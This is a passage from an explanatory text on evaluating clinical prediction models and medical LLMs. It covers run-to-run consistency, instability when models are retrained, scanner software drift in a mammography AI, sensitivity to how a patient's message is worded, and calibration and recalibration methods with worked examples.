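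The two studies show that, after local preparation, clinicians in Kenyan primary care can use an American LLM without obvious harm to patients. They do not measure how much performance the model lost in the move, because nobody ran the same test in the United States. Penda is also unusual in having regular audits and years of experience with electronic records, so a rural public clinic could see larger benefits or none. According to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, the researchers say the findings still need testing in richer countries, where standards of care are already high.

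## Checking that the same case gets the same answer

Testing a system once on each case can't show whether it would give the same answer again. Checking for consistency takes four further comparisons. A tester can run the same input again, or change it in a way that should not matter, such as adding a typing error to a patient's message. The tester can also compare the system with a rebuilt or updated version, and compare its accuracy between groups of patients. A system that works well for men and badly for women is not consistent, even if its answer to each case stays the same.

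A model can pass these checks and still give wrong answers. One that calls every X-ray normal is perfectly consistent but misses every case of pneumonia. A system can also be right on average but inconsistent. Suppose a program that checks prescriptions is right 90% of the time. It might always be wrong about the same 10% of prescriptions, or it might have a 10% chance of being wrong each time it checks any prescription. If the errors are always on the same prescriptions, a hospital could find out which ones the program gets wrong and have a pharmacist check those. Otherwise, an error could occur on any prescription, so the hospital wouldn't know which ones to check.

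### Measuring agreement between runs

The simplest measure is the share of runs that gave the commonest answer. If ten runs on one case give answer A seven times and answer B three times, that share is 70%. A doctor who asks once and a colleague who asks again would agree less often than this suggests. Ten runs make 45 pairs. The seven As make 21 matching pairs and the three Bs make 3, so two randomly chosen runs agree 24 times in 45, or 53%. If n runs include n_k that gave answer k, the general formula is:

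pairwise agreement = Σ n_k (n_k − 1) / [n (n − 1)]

Here that is (7 × 6 + 3 × 2) / (10 × 9) = 48/90, or about 53%. A claim that a model is "70% consistent" therefore means little without the measure used. Ten runs on one case are also too few for a precise estimate. If a model gives A in seven of ten runs, the 95% confidence interval for its long-run share of As goes from about 35% to 93%, so testers need to average over many cases. Those should include difficult cases, since almost any model will give consistent answers on easy ones, such as a broken leg.

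When the output is text, evaluators must also decide what counts as the same answer. Two summaries can mean the same thing in different words, or have nearly identical wording but give different doses. Some researchers use agreement between runs as a measure of an LLM's confidence, but a model can make the same mistake in every run.

### Equally good models that disagree about patients

Once trained, a conventional model usually gives the same output for the same input. Its answers can change when a developer trains it again. Training a neural network starts from random values and goes through the cases in random order, so two runs on the same data produce different models.

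In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the original setting. The training data do not contain enough information to choose between these models, which may behave very differently in other settings. Shortcuts are a separate problem. One skin cancer model relied on the surgical ink around suspicious moles, and every retrained model would tend to learn the same shortcut. With underspecification, one training run may produce a model that works on a new scanner and the next run a model that does not, even though both do equally well on the usual test.

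D'Amour and colleagues trained ten models to detect diabetic eye disease, changing only the random starting values for fine-tuning. The models' AUROCs varied more on 287 images from an unfamiliar type of camera than on 3,712 images from the standard test set, and a statistical test suggested that the smaller sample did not explain the difference. Two of the models were similarly calibrated on the four familiar camera types but clearly differed on the unfamiliar one. A model's calibration at a clinic with an unfamiliar camera could therefore depend on its random starting values.

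A model also depends on which patients are in its development data. Riley and Collins (2023), in *Stability of clinical prediction models developed using statistical or machine learning methods*, distinguish stability in the average predicted risk, in the spread of risks, in subgroups and in individual patients. They simulated 1,000 models, each built from a different sample of 100 patients from the same population. The true average risk was 50%, and the average predicted risk was between 42% and 58% for nearly all the models. But predictions for one patient whose true risk was about 50% ranged from 14% to 85%. Even with 5,000 patients per model, predictions for such a patient could be off by about 10 percentage points.

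A real developer has only one dataset, so Riley and Collins recommend a bootstrap check. The developer draws patients at random from the dataset, allowing repeats, until the new sample is as large as the original. They rebuild the model in the same way, use it to predict the risk of every original patient, and repeat all of this at least 200 times. The spread of a patient's predictions shows how much that patient's result depends on who was in the data. When the model was built from 40,830 heart attack patients in the GUSTO-I trial, the rebuilt models' predictions of death within 30 days differed from the original model's by an average of 0.27 percentage points. When it was built from 300 of those patients, the average difference was 3 percentage points, and a patient whose original prediction was 50% could get anything from 10% to 80%.

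Miller and Blume (2026), in *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare*, separated the effect of the data from the effect of chance during training. They trained each model 100 times and calculated two measures for each patient. The first is the width of the range that holds the middle 95% of the patient's predictions. The second, the decision flip rate, is the share of pairs of runs that put the patient on opposite sides of the alert threshold, or one minus the pairwise agreement.

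In simulated data with 500 training patients, a logistic regression and a two-layer neural network were almost equally accurate (73.4% and 73.0%). But when each run used a new sample of patients, the range of predictions for patients with a true risk between 40% and 50% was 26 percentage points wide for the logistic regression and 49 for the neural network. When only the random values used in training changed, the logistic regression's predictions were identical and the neural network's range was 14 points. That is less than a third of its range with new data, although the paper's abstract calls the two sources of variation comparable. Training on 5,000 patients narrowed the ranges for new data to 8 points for the logistic regression and 13 to 15 for the neural network.

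A wide range of predictions for the same patient matters most near the threshold for flagging. In the GUSTO-I data, the neural networks' predictions varied most for high-risk patients, well above the 7% threshold, so most of them would have been flagged anyway. Such variation matters more when a hospital can treat only the few patients at the top of a ranked list. According to Miller and Blume, *Instability in clinical risk stratification models using deep learning* (2022) found that retraining a model on identical data put high-risk patients in a significantly different order.

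The choice of statistical method can also change decisions. In *Prediction models developed using artificial intelligence* (Yusufujiang, Andaur Navarro and colleagues, 2026), five methods used the same six facts to predict deep vein thrombosis, a blood clot usually in the leg, in 6,087 patients with suspicious symptoms. The researchers set the threshold at a 2% risk because a missed clot can be fatal.

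| Method | AUROC | Sensitivity (%) | Specificity (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.84 | 98 | 31 |
| Ridge logistic regression | 0.84 | 100 | 0 |
| Neural network | 0.84 | 82 | 75 |
| Support vector machine | 0.82 | 100 | 0 |
| Random forest | 0.81 | 81 | 81 |

The first three models have the same AUROC, but ridge regression flagged everyone, ordinary logistic regression missed about 20 of the 1,146 clots, and the neural network missed about 200. Yusufujiang and colleagues describe the neural network as well calibrated, but by their figures, about 5% of the patients it placed below the 2% threshold had a clot. Its lowest probabilities were evidently too low, so part of the disagreement between the models is a calibration error that a developer could correct. The researchers also tested the models on the same patients they had used to build them, which usually makes models look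 more accurate than they are.

If a simple model is as accurate as a complex one and its predictions are more stable, developers should choose the simple one, as Miller and Blume recommend. Training on more patients also makes predictions more stable. Developers should publish the bootstrap results with the AUROC, because two models with the same AUROC can give different predictions for many of the same patients.

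### When the equipment or the software changes

A model can start giving different answers without being retrained if the equipment that feeds it changes. This happened with Mia, a commercial program that scores mammograms for signs of cancer, when researchers ran it on 55,916 past screening visits from the Grampian region of Scotland. Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women for further tests at the threshold its maker had set in advance, compared with the 5.0% the screening service had recalled. Mia ranked the images well, with an AUROC of 0.95, but the threshold did not suit the site.

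The maker calculated a new threshold from local images. Monthly results then showed that the share of women Mia flagged had jumped on four of the five mammography machines, at a different date on each. The dates matched an upgrade of the machines' software from version 1.7 to 1.8, and Mia itself had not changed. It flagged 8.3% to 13.2% of women per month with the old machine software and 23.8% to 38.6% with the new.

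The staggered dates make the upgrade a much more likely cause than a change in the women who came for screening. The recall rates of the radiology staff who read the images first also support this, with monthly rates between 3.8% and 6.9% before the upgrade and between 2.5% and 7.9% after it. The staff apparently adjusted to the new images or never noticed a difference, while the program's results changed sharply.

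The remedy was a separate threshold for each software version, 0.27 for the old and 0.43 for the new. With these, Mia would have recalled 13.0% of women and caught 91.4% of the cancers that screening had found. The first human reader recalled 5.4% and caught 86.1%. But setting a threshold requires cancer cases from the same software version, and a clinic that has just upgraded its machines has none. Here, so few women had been screened on the new software that the maker had to obtain 35 additional cancer cases.

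An AI system that does well on old images can still have the same problem in live use. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a test of Google's mammography system on 115,973 past mammograms from five British screening services. The system found more cancers than the first reader. But in a silent trial at 12 sites, the data had shifted and the researchers had to recalibrate the system's threshold.

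Updating the AI itself can also help some patients more than others. AuntMinnieEurope's *Attention turns to value of AI updates in breast screening*, a trade news report, describes an update that gave the highest score to a larger share of the cancers found at screening. The update made no difference for interval cancers, which are found between screening rounds. A single figure for both groups would not have shown this difference.

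### How a good average can hide a weak subgroup

If a model is right for 95% of 900 patients in a majority group and 45% of 100 patients in a minority group, its overall accuracy is 90%, even though it is wrong for more than half of the minority group. Reporting accuracy for each group shows the difference, but only if the hospital records the relevant characteristic and has enough patients in every group.

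Retraining can change which groups a model performs poorly on. D'Amour and colleagues also trained ten models to identify skin conditions, again changing only the random starting values. Accuracy varied more between models within some skin types than it did overall. The researchers shuffled the skin-type labels at random to estimate how much variation small groups alone would produce. Chance could explain the variation for three of the four types they reported, but less easily for type IV, a light brown skin tone (p = 0.03, 798 images). One result like this among four tests is weak evidence, and they call the analysis exploratory. Still, it is a reason to repeat subgroup tests after every retraining, since a good result for the old model may not apply to the new one.

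Predictions can also be less stable for some groups of patients than for others. When Riley and Collins rebuilt a model that predicts death after a heart attack, using data from 752 patients, the rebuilt models' predictions differed from the original's by an average of 2.7 percentage points for women and 1.7 for men. They do not think this gap is large enough to call the model unfair, partly because women had slightly higher predicted risks, and higher risks tend to vary more. The Google study found no systematic differences between demographic groups, so the problem does not arise everywhere, but a hospital still has to check for it among its own patients.

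### Why a language model's answers vary

An LLM, unlike a finished conventional model, often gives different answers to exactly the same input. It writes one token at a time, calculating a score for every possible next token and turning the scores into probabilities. The software then picks a token at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much chance matters. If s_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature, then:

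probability of token i = exp(s_i / T) / Σ exp(s_j / T)

Suppose the model gives "urgent" a 60% chance and "routine" a 40% chance at a temperature of 1. Lowering the temperature to 0.2 raises the chance of "urgent" to 88%, and at 0 the software always picks the more likely word. Each token influences the ones after it, so one different word early on can lead to different advice.

Even at a temperature of 0, the answers may not be identical. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. For example, a machine that kept only three significant figures would add 4 to 1,000 and get 1,000, then add another 4 and get 1,000 again. If it added the two 4s first, it would get 1,010. Real rounding errors are far smaller, but an LLM makes an enormous number of calculations. To save time, providers process many users' requests together, and the number of requests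 can change the order of the additions. If two tokens have nearly equal scores, this can change which one scores higher. The same question could therefore get one answer at a busy time of day and another at night.

The provider may also replace the model under the same product name, or change its hidden instructions and safety filters, without telling the hospital. Asking the same question again a minute later would reveal random variation, but detecting these changes requires comparing new answers with stored ones.

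Many tests of medical AI can't show how much these sources of variation matter because the model answers each question only once. Feier, Kocaman and colleagues (2026), in *A Multi-Domain Red Teaming Framework for Safety, Robustness, and Fairness Evaluation*, gave eleven LLMs 690 difficult medical scenarios and scored the answers from 0 to 1. Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.973 but scored 0 on at least one scenario, while GPT-5 averaged 0.979 and never scored below 0.53. The paper treats a small spread of scores across scenarios as a sign of stability, but the number of answers implies that each model answered each scenario once, so the spread can't show whether a model would give the same answer again. A score of 0 could be a mistake the model always makes, which the developer would need to correct in training, or one it would make once in fifty attempts, which asking several times might catch.

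The comparison between models is also open to doubt. GPT-5 gave the initial scores, including those for its own answers. People reviewed about a tenth of the answers and found that GPT-5 tended to score too generously when a sympathetic tone hid missing safety advice. All the authors work for a healthcare AI company.

### Harmless changes to a patient's message

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, measured the effect of wording separately from random variation. They took 61 messages attached to summaries of cancer cases and 147 health questions from Reddit, leaving out conditions that depend on sex. They made nine altered versions of each message, then asked GPT-4, two versions of Llama 3 and the medical model Palmyra-Med to respond. Each model answered three times at a temperature of 0.7. They checked whether each response advised the patient to manage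 the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource.

The models sometimes changed their advice when they answered the original message again, so the researchers subtracted the rate of those changes from the rate for altered messages. The table shows the difference in percentage points. The last column covers cases where the altered message led the model to recommend self-care to a patient who, according to clinicians, needed more than that.

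| Change to the message | Self-care advice changed | Advice to see a clinician changed | Wrongly switched to self-care |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dramatic language | 12.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 1.8 | 2.3 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 | 1.7 | 5.1 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 | 2.7 | 3.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 3.1 | 1.8 |
| Exclamation marks | 6.8 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 0.9 | 3.1 |
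| All lower case | 6.0 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| All capitals | 5.4 | 2.1 | 2.9 |

The rows for letter case and spaces are the best evidence that the models reacted to things they should have ignored. These changes carry no medical information, yet they changed the self-care advice in 5 to 6 cases per hundred beyond the usual variation. The largest figures are the hardest to interpret. Another LLM rewrote the messages in dramatic language and made them 10% to 15% longer, and a doctor might also respond differently to a patient who sounds more distressed. Sex can legitimately change the likelihood of a disease that affects both men and women.

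Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, but more patients who needed care received advice to stay at home, which a test that reported only accuracy would have missed. The effect also differed by sex. With extra spaces, for example, the models made about 7% more errors for female patients than for male patients. In a separate experiment with 1,333 exam-style cases, diagnostic accuracy fell by about 7 points on average, whether the model read the full case or received the details in conversation with a simulated patient.

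The smallest Llama model wrote four of the nine sets of alterations and also classified the responses, so some of the apparent changes may be its mistakes. The researchers checked its work by hand and plan to use human annotators in future. All four models are now old, so the exact percentages are a poor guide to current ones. Feier's tests included some newer models, and changing a patient's demographic details increased errors on questions about fairness by 10% to 20%. Clinicians reviewing the answers found recommendations that had changed without a medical reason, some of which the automatic scoring had missed. The problem had evidently not disappeared, but Feier and colleagues did not repeat the questions to check how much of the change was random variation.

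### Making the answers more consistent

A hospital can start by using one fixed version of a model. Many providers offer dated versions of an LLM that they promise not to alter, and a hospital that runs a model on its own computers decides when to replace it. This prevents unannounced changes, but providers eventually retire old versions, and a frozen model keeps its mistakes and outdated guidelines. The hospital also has to record its scanners' software versions, since freezing Mia would not have prevented the jump in Grampian.

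Fixing the model's settings, especially setting the temperature to 0, removes most of the random variation, but it can also create false confidence. If "urgent" has a 51% chance and "routine" 49%, the model will now output "urgent" almost every time, and repeated runs won't show how close the decision was. A stray space in the input could still reverse it. Testers should therefore try several rewordings that keep the same meaning, even when repeated runs agree.

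Combining the answers from several runs reduces random variation further. Suppose an LLM gives the right answer to a yes-or-no question in 70% of runs. If the hospital runs it five times and takes the majority answer, that answer will be right 84% of the time. Two such votes will agree 73% of the time, compared with 58% for two single runs. But if the model is right in only 30% of runs, the majority will be right just 16% of the time, so voting increases errors on questions the model usually gets wrong. Voting over five runs also takes five times as much computing, and it does not work directly for free text such as discharge summaries, which have no majority answer to count.

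Developers of conventional models can likewise average the predictions of models from several training runs. This helps when the models make different errors, but not when a change in the input shifts all their predictions in the same direction. Mia already combined several models, but its recall rate still rose about threefold.

Structured input can reduce differences in wording. A form can ask for age, symptoms, duration and current drugs in separate boxes, and software can remove extra spaces and standardise letter case before the LLM receives the text. Cleaning up spaces is easy and carries almost no risk. Forms are riskier because patients may not know which symptoms matter, as Bean's participants often did not, and a fixed list can miss an unexpected detail that would have changed the diagnosis. Rewriting the message with a second LLM would preserve more detail than a form but add another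 source of variation.

Before an update, a hospital can run a regression test by putting the same cases through the old and new versions and comparing the answers. (The name comes from software engineering, where a regression is a step backwards, and is unrelated to logistic regression.) The comparison has to be case by case, because two versions could each get 180 of 200 cases right but make their 20 mistakes on entirely different patients. The average would stay the same while 20 previously correct answers became wrong. For an LLM, each version should answer every case several times, as in Gourabathina's experiment, or the hospital may mistake ordinary variation for an effect of the update.

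The number of cases limits what a regression test can find. If an update causes new errors in 1% of cases, a random set of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them, and lowering that chance to 5% takes about 300 cases. Rare but dangerous situations, such as a severe drug interaction, need to be added deliberately. Testing before an update also can't catch changes that the provider doesn't announce or scanner upgrades that the AI team hears about afterwards, so hospitals need to keep checking the system after release.

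## Checking and correcting the probabilities of prediction models

Even a consistent model can give the wrong probability. Doctors often treat or refer a patient once the estimated risk passes a threshold, so they need accurate risks as well as the correct ranking of patients. If a model gave every patient exactly twice the true risk, its ranking and AUROC would be the same as those of a model with correct risks, but many patients would receive unnecessary treatment.

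*Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) describes how two British models of ten-year cardiovascular risk performed on two million patients. NICE Framingham had an AUROC of 0.776 and QRISK2 had 0.771, so a buyer who looked only at ranking would have slightly preferred Framingham. But QRISK2 was well calibrated, while Framingham overestimated risk. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, Framingham would have selected 206 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and QRISK2 would have selected 110.

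The risk threshold at which doctors choose to treat reflects how many unnecessary treatments they will accept for each necessary one. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain this with ADNEX, a model that estimates the chance that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons who choose the more extensive operation at a risk of 10% or more accept up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each woman who needs one. At a threshold of 20%, they accept up to four. The 10% threshold corresponds to the nine-to-one ratio only if about 10 in 100 women with a predicted risk of 10% have cancer.

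### Measuring calibration

The table shows 1,000 imaginary patients and a model that predicts exactly twice the observed risk. The model's AUROC is 0.79, and halving every prediction would not change it.

| Patients | Predicted risk (%) | Predicted cases | Observed cases | Observed risk (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4 | 20 | 10 | 2 |
| 200 | 20 | 40 | 20 | 10 |
| 200 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 15 |
| 100 | 80 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

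The simplest measure is the ratio of observed to expected cases (O:E). Here it is 100/200 = 0.5, because the model predicted twice as many cases as occurred. However, the ratio can be a perfect 1 even when a model overestimates some patients' risks and underestimates others', because the errors cancel out.

The calibration intercept measures the same average error on the log-odds scale, where logit(p) = ln[p / (1 − p)]. It is the number a that must be added to every patient's logit(p) to make the predicted total match the observed total. Here it is −1.16, so the best single correction multiplies every patient's predicted odds by e^−1.16, or about 0.31. Errors in opposite directions can cancel out in this measure too.

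The calibration slope shows whether the predictions are too spread out. It is the value of b in a logistic regression of the outcomes on the predictions:

logit(risk) = a + b × logit(p)

The ideal slope is 1, but the slope in the table is 0.73, which means that the predictions are too extreme as well as too high. Doubling the risk distorts the odds much more when the risk is high. Going from 2% to 4% roughly doubles the odds, but going from 40% to 80% multiplies them by six. An intercept of 0 and a slope of 1 do not guarantee that every risk is right, because a straight line can miss errors in the middle of the range.

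A calibration curve shows where a model's errors are by plotting predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed risk on the vertical axis. A perfectly calibrated model follows the diagonal. The four points here all lie below it, and the gap widens as predicted risk rises. In real data nearly every patient has a different prediction, so researchers have to group patients or fit a smooth line through the outcomes, and either choice affects the curve. Van Calster and McLernon's paper cites a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the condition and 200 without for a precise curve.

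Expected calibration error (ECE) reduces the curve to one number, the average gap between predicted and observed risk, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (n_k / n) × |predicted risk_k − observed risk_k|

For the table, this gives 0.5 × 2 + 0.2 × 10 + 0.2 × 15 + 0.1 × 40 = 10 percentage points. The number does not show whether the predicted risks are too high or too low, and it changes with the choice of groups. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is a version that uses a smooth curve instead of groups.

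The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the patient has the condition and 0 otherwise. Lower scores are better. The doubled predictions score 0.100, while the correct risks would score 0.077. Giving every patient the average risk of 10% would score 0.090, which is better than the model's score. The Brier score reflects both ranking and calibration, so a poor score alone is not enough to tell which is the problem. It also depends on prevalence, which makes scores from different hospitals hard to compare.

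None of these measures counts the consequences for patients. Net benefit does, by subtracting false positives from true positives at the exchange rate that the threshold t implies:

net benefit = true positives / n − (false positives / n) × t / (1 − t)

At a threshold of 20%, the model in the table flags 500 patients, of whom 90 have the condition and 410 do not. Each false positive counts a quarter as much as a true positive, so the net benefit is 90 − 410/4 = −12.5 per 1,000 patients, which is worse than treating nobody. With the correct risks, doctors would treat only the last group, and the net benefit would be 40 − 60/4 = 25 per 1,000.

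### Correcting for a change in prevalence

When only prevalence has changed, a hospital can correct the probabilities without following up any patients. As in the earlier example of false alarms, a patient's findings multiply the starting odds of disease by some factor. If only prevalence has changed, that factor stays the same and only the starting odds need replacing. With an old prevalence of π₁ and a new one of π₂:

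new odds = old odds × [π₂ / (1 − π₂)] / [π₁ / (1 − π₁)]

If prevalence falls from 10% to 2%, the correction factor for the odds is (0.02/0.98) / (0.10/0.90) = 0.184. A predicted risk of 30% has odds of 0.429, which the correction reduces to 0.079, or a risk of 7.3%. A hospital that wants to treat at a real risk of 30% but leaves the scores uncorrected would have to raise its threshold to 70%.

*Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) gives a workflow for handling changes in prevalence in medical image classifiers. It found that researchers rarely took prevalence into account and most often judged these classifiers by measures such as accuracy, which changes with prevalence.

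The correction can make predicted risks less accurate if the relation between findings and disease has also changed. Van Calster and McLernon's paper describes a model for blocked coronary arteries in patients with chest pain. Its developers used data from 18 centres where 31% of patients had the disease, and another team tested it in Innsbruck, where 44% did. The correction would have multiplied every patient's odds by 1.75. But the model's risks were already too high in Innsbruck, with a calibration intercept of −1.04, so the odds needed to be multiplied by about 0.35. A predicted risk of 30% would have risen to 43%, when adjusting for the average error would have lowered it to about 13%. The model must have associated the Innsbruck patients' findings with more disease than those patients had.

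A hospital therefore needs at least some outcomes of its own to find out whether the formula is safe to use.

### Recalibrating with local outcomes

Recalibration uses those outcomes to correct a model's probabilities without changing what it has learned from the inputs. The most cautious method is the intercept update, which estimates one number:

logit(new risk) = logit(p) + a

Correcting a model with only its calibration intercept is the right choice when all its odds are wrong by about the same factor, as after a pure change in prevalence. *Recalibrating prognostic models to improve predictions of in‐hospital child mortality* applied this correction to models for hospitals with few resources, leaving the weight of every symptom and sign unchanged.

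Logistic recalibration, which machine-learning researchers call Platt scaling, estimates two numbers:

logit(new risk) = a + b × logit(p)

Updating both the intercept and the slope suits a model whose predicted risks are too extreme as well as too high or too low overall. Predicted risks are often too extreme when developers fit a complicated model to data from too few patients. The intercept a is fitted together with the slope, so it usually differs from the intercept in the simpler update.

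Temperature scaling divides every log-odds value by one number, T:

logit(new risk) = logit(p) / T

A temperature (T) above 1 moves all predictions towards 50%, and a T below 1 moves them away from it, except for predictions of exactly 50%, which do not change. The method works for overconfident models, such as image classifiers whose high probabilities of cancer are too high and whose low ones are too low. It works poorly when the predicted risks are too high for all patients.

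Isotonic regression finds the corrected risks that best fit the observed outcomes, without assuming a formula. Its only condition is that a patient with a higher original score never gets a lower corrected risk. When a higher-scoring group has a lower proportion of cases than the group below it, the method merges the two and gives both the same risk. It suits large samples in which the calibration curve bends in ways that a slope and an intercept can't describe.

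Applying all four to the imaginary patients shows the differences. The figures are percentages.

| Original prediction | Observed risk | Intercept update | Intercept and slope | Temperature scaling | Isotonic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2 | 1.3 | 2.6 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 20 | 10 | 7.2 | 9.1 | 17.8 | 10 |
| 30 | 15 | 11.8 | 12.9 | 28.2 | 15 |
| 80 | 40 | 55.5 | 42.9 | 82.2 | 40 |

The intercept update gets the total right but leaves the highest risk far too high. Adding a slope fixes most of that. Temperature scaling hardly helps, because most predictions need to move away from 50% and the highest needs to move towards it. Isotonic regression looks perfect only because it is being checked on the patients it was fitted to, and it would have fitted any chance variation among them just as closely.

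A better-calibrated model can look worse when judged by accuracy. When researchers tested ADNEX on 894 women, it ranked their risk well (AUROC 0.91), but 23% more women had cancer than it predicted. Van Calster and colleagues corrected it by logistic recalibration. The Brier score improved, and the model detected more cancers at the 10% threshold. Accuracy fell because the model also flagged more women with benign tumours. This trade-off is sensible because using a 10% threshold means accepting nine unnecessary operations for one necessary operation.

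### How many local patients it takes

A correction based on too few patients can do harm. If 10% of patients have the condition, a sample of 100 contains about 10 cases. The standard error of the intercept is then at least 1/√(100 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.33, so chance alone could lead the hospital to nearly double or nearly halve every patient's predicted odds. With 500 patients, chance would probably shift the odds by a factor of no more than about 1.3.

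Small samples affect flexible methods more because these methods estimate each part of the curve from fewer patients. If the table had a tenth as many patients, the highest-risk group would have ten members and four expected cases. About a third of the time, chance would produce two or fewer cases, or six or more. Isotonic regression would then set that group's risk at about 20% or lower, or about 60% or higher, when the true risk is 40%. Logistic recalibration is less affected because it uses all the patients to estimate the same two numbers.

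Ebrahim (2026), in *Tabular foundation models are not a shortcut to calibrated clinical risk prediction*, measured these effects in simulations, where every patient's true risk is known. The study compared conventional statistical models with three tabular foundation models, which developers pretrain on large numbers of simulated tables. These models take a hospital's records as a prompt and return risks without any fitting. In one scenario, where 10% of patients had the event, the average error of the model TabPFN-3.5 was 1.5 percentage points. Logistic recalibration on 100 local patients raised the error to 3.5 points. Recalibration on 500 patients usually left the error about the same or slightly lower, and reduced it greatly only when the original model was poor. Isotonic regression was the worst recalibration method at both sample sizes.

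Recalibration on 500 patients also increased error, by 0.4 to 1.1 points in most models, when the model had already been trained on 3,000 patients from the same population. The predicted risks needed little correction, so recalibration mostly added noise. *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* likewise found that, in a simulation with a constant event rate, updated models ended up less well calibrated than the one left unchanged.

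The benefit was much larger on real data from populations with different event rates. In the International Stroke Trial, 80% of the patients used to build the models died or became dependent, compared with 55% of those used to test them. In a sepsis dataset, the event rate rose from 4.9% to 19%. These shifts made every model's probabilities less accurate. Logistic recalibration using data from 500 local patients cut the average error from 20–22 points to about 2 in the stroke data and from 12–14 points to about 3 in the sepsis data.

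The prevalence formula would have corrected much of this. It implies an intercept of −1.19 for the stroke data, where Ebrahim measured −1.1 to −1.5, and +1.52 for sepsis, where Ebrahim measured +1.2 to +1.5. Innsbruck was the opposite case, and nobody could have distinguished the two situations using prevalence alone.

Ebrahim recommends at least 500 local patients for logistic recalibration. This is a reasonable starting point but not a general rule, because 500 patients include 50 cases at a prevalence of 10% and only 10 at 2%. The number needed also depends on how wrong the model was beforehand. A hospital can fit the correction on some of its patients and check that it reduces the error in the rest.

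TabICLv2, another of the three models in the same study, has a default temperature of 0.9, which moves its predictions further from 50%. When events are rare, nearly all predictions are below 50%, so this setting lowers them. At a true event rate of 3%, the model's average prediction was only about 2.4%, even with 3,000 training patients. When Ebrahim changed the temperature to 1.0 at an event rate of 10%, the share of samples in which the model met the study's basic calibration standard rose from 8–13% to 62–71%.

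### Drift in the veterans' hospitals

A model's probabilities can also become inaccurate at a hospital that never changes the model. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (Davis and colleagues, 2017) provides well-known early evidence from models for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. The study built seven regression and machine learning models on 2003 admissions to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals and tested each on patients from the next nine years.

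The models continued to rank patients about as well as before, with AUROCs of roughly 0.75 throughout (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023, *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model*). But all seven increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury. The share of patients who developed it fell from 7.7% to 6.2% over the period, and Davis and colleagues linked the growing overestimation strongly to this fall. If nothing else had changed, the prevalence formula would have multiplied every patient's odds by 0.79, lowering a predicted risk of 20% to 16.5%.

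As the relation between findings and kidney injury shifted, overestimation grew in the regression models but remained small and stable in the random forest (which averages many decision trees) and the neural network. The choice of method does not fully explain this difference, however. In her thesis, *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models*, Davis (2017) also followed models predicting death within 30 days of admission, and among these, one penalised form of logistic regression drifted about as little as the random forest.

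The error was larger for EuroSCORE, which predicts deaths in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and Steyerberg's paper summarises its record over 317,292 operations in Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model's average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, 2.8% died but the average prediction had risen to 7.6%. The AUROC showed no steady decline. Patients had become older, which raised their scores, and surgeons may have become more willing to operate on people at high risk. Care had also improved, so patients with the same risk factors were less likely to die than before. Correcting for both the initial error and the fall in deaths would have lowered the final average prediction only to roughly 3.8%, still above the 2.8% who died.

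Drift does not always affect decisions. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* followed models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals and found stable AUROCs. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but the models' net benefit did not decline. Errors far from the decision threshold rarely change what a doctor does, so a hospital should first check the predicted risks near its own threshold.

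### Calibration at new sites, and how often anyone reports it

Later studies have also found that models used in a new setting can still rank patients well but give inaccurate probabilities. *An explainable and leakage-aware machine learning model for early risk stratification* tested a model that predicts which thyroid cancers will resist radioactive iodine. At an outside hospital, its AUROC was close to 0.90, but its O:E ratio was 0.613, meaning it predicted about 63% more cases than occurred. Its calibration slope was 0.304, so when the model gave one patient ten times the odds of another, the real odds differed only about twofold (10^0.304).

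The size of the error also varies widely between sites. Van Calster and Steyerberg's paper reports on a model for predicting death from COVID-19 that researchers tested on 24 groups of patients in 16 countries. The pooled O:E ratio was 0.65, but the ratio in a new group could fall anywhere from 0.23 to 1.89. One hospital might see about a quarter of the deaths the model predicted and another nearly twice as many as predicted, so a correction based on the first hospital's data would not suit the second.

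*Validation is not enough* followed clinical AI systems already in use and found that calibration worsened earlier and more than ranking did. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs and late-arriving data than with changes in the patients. This does not prove that the data problems caused the decline, but it suggests checking the incoming data before recalibrating.

Many researchers still don't report calibration. *Machine Learning for Predicting Delayed Graft Function and Graft Survival* reviewed 156 reports on models for kidney transplant patients, of which 70 (45%) assessed calibration in some way and only 11 gave a slope or intercept. Hassan, El Meligy and Talaat (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Versus Conventional Methods for NCCN Risk Stratification*, reviewed 43 studies that compared AI with standard ways of judging risk in prostate cancer. AI usually ranked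 patients better, but fewer of the studies reported calibration. For coronary disease, *Comparing machine learning models and traditional approaches* could not include calibration in its meta-analysis because most studies had omitted it or measured it by unsuitable methods, so the comparison covers how well models rank patients but not whether their predicted risks are usable.

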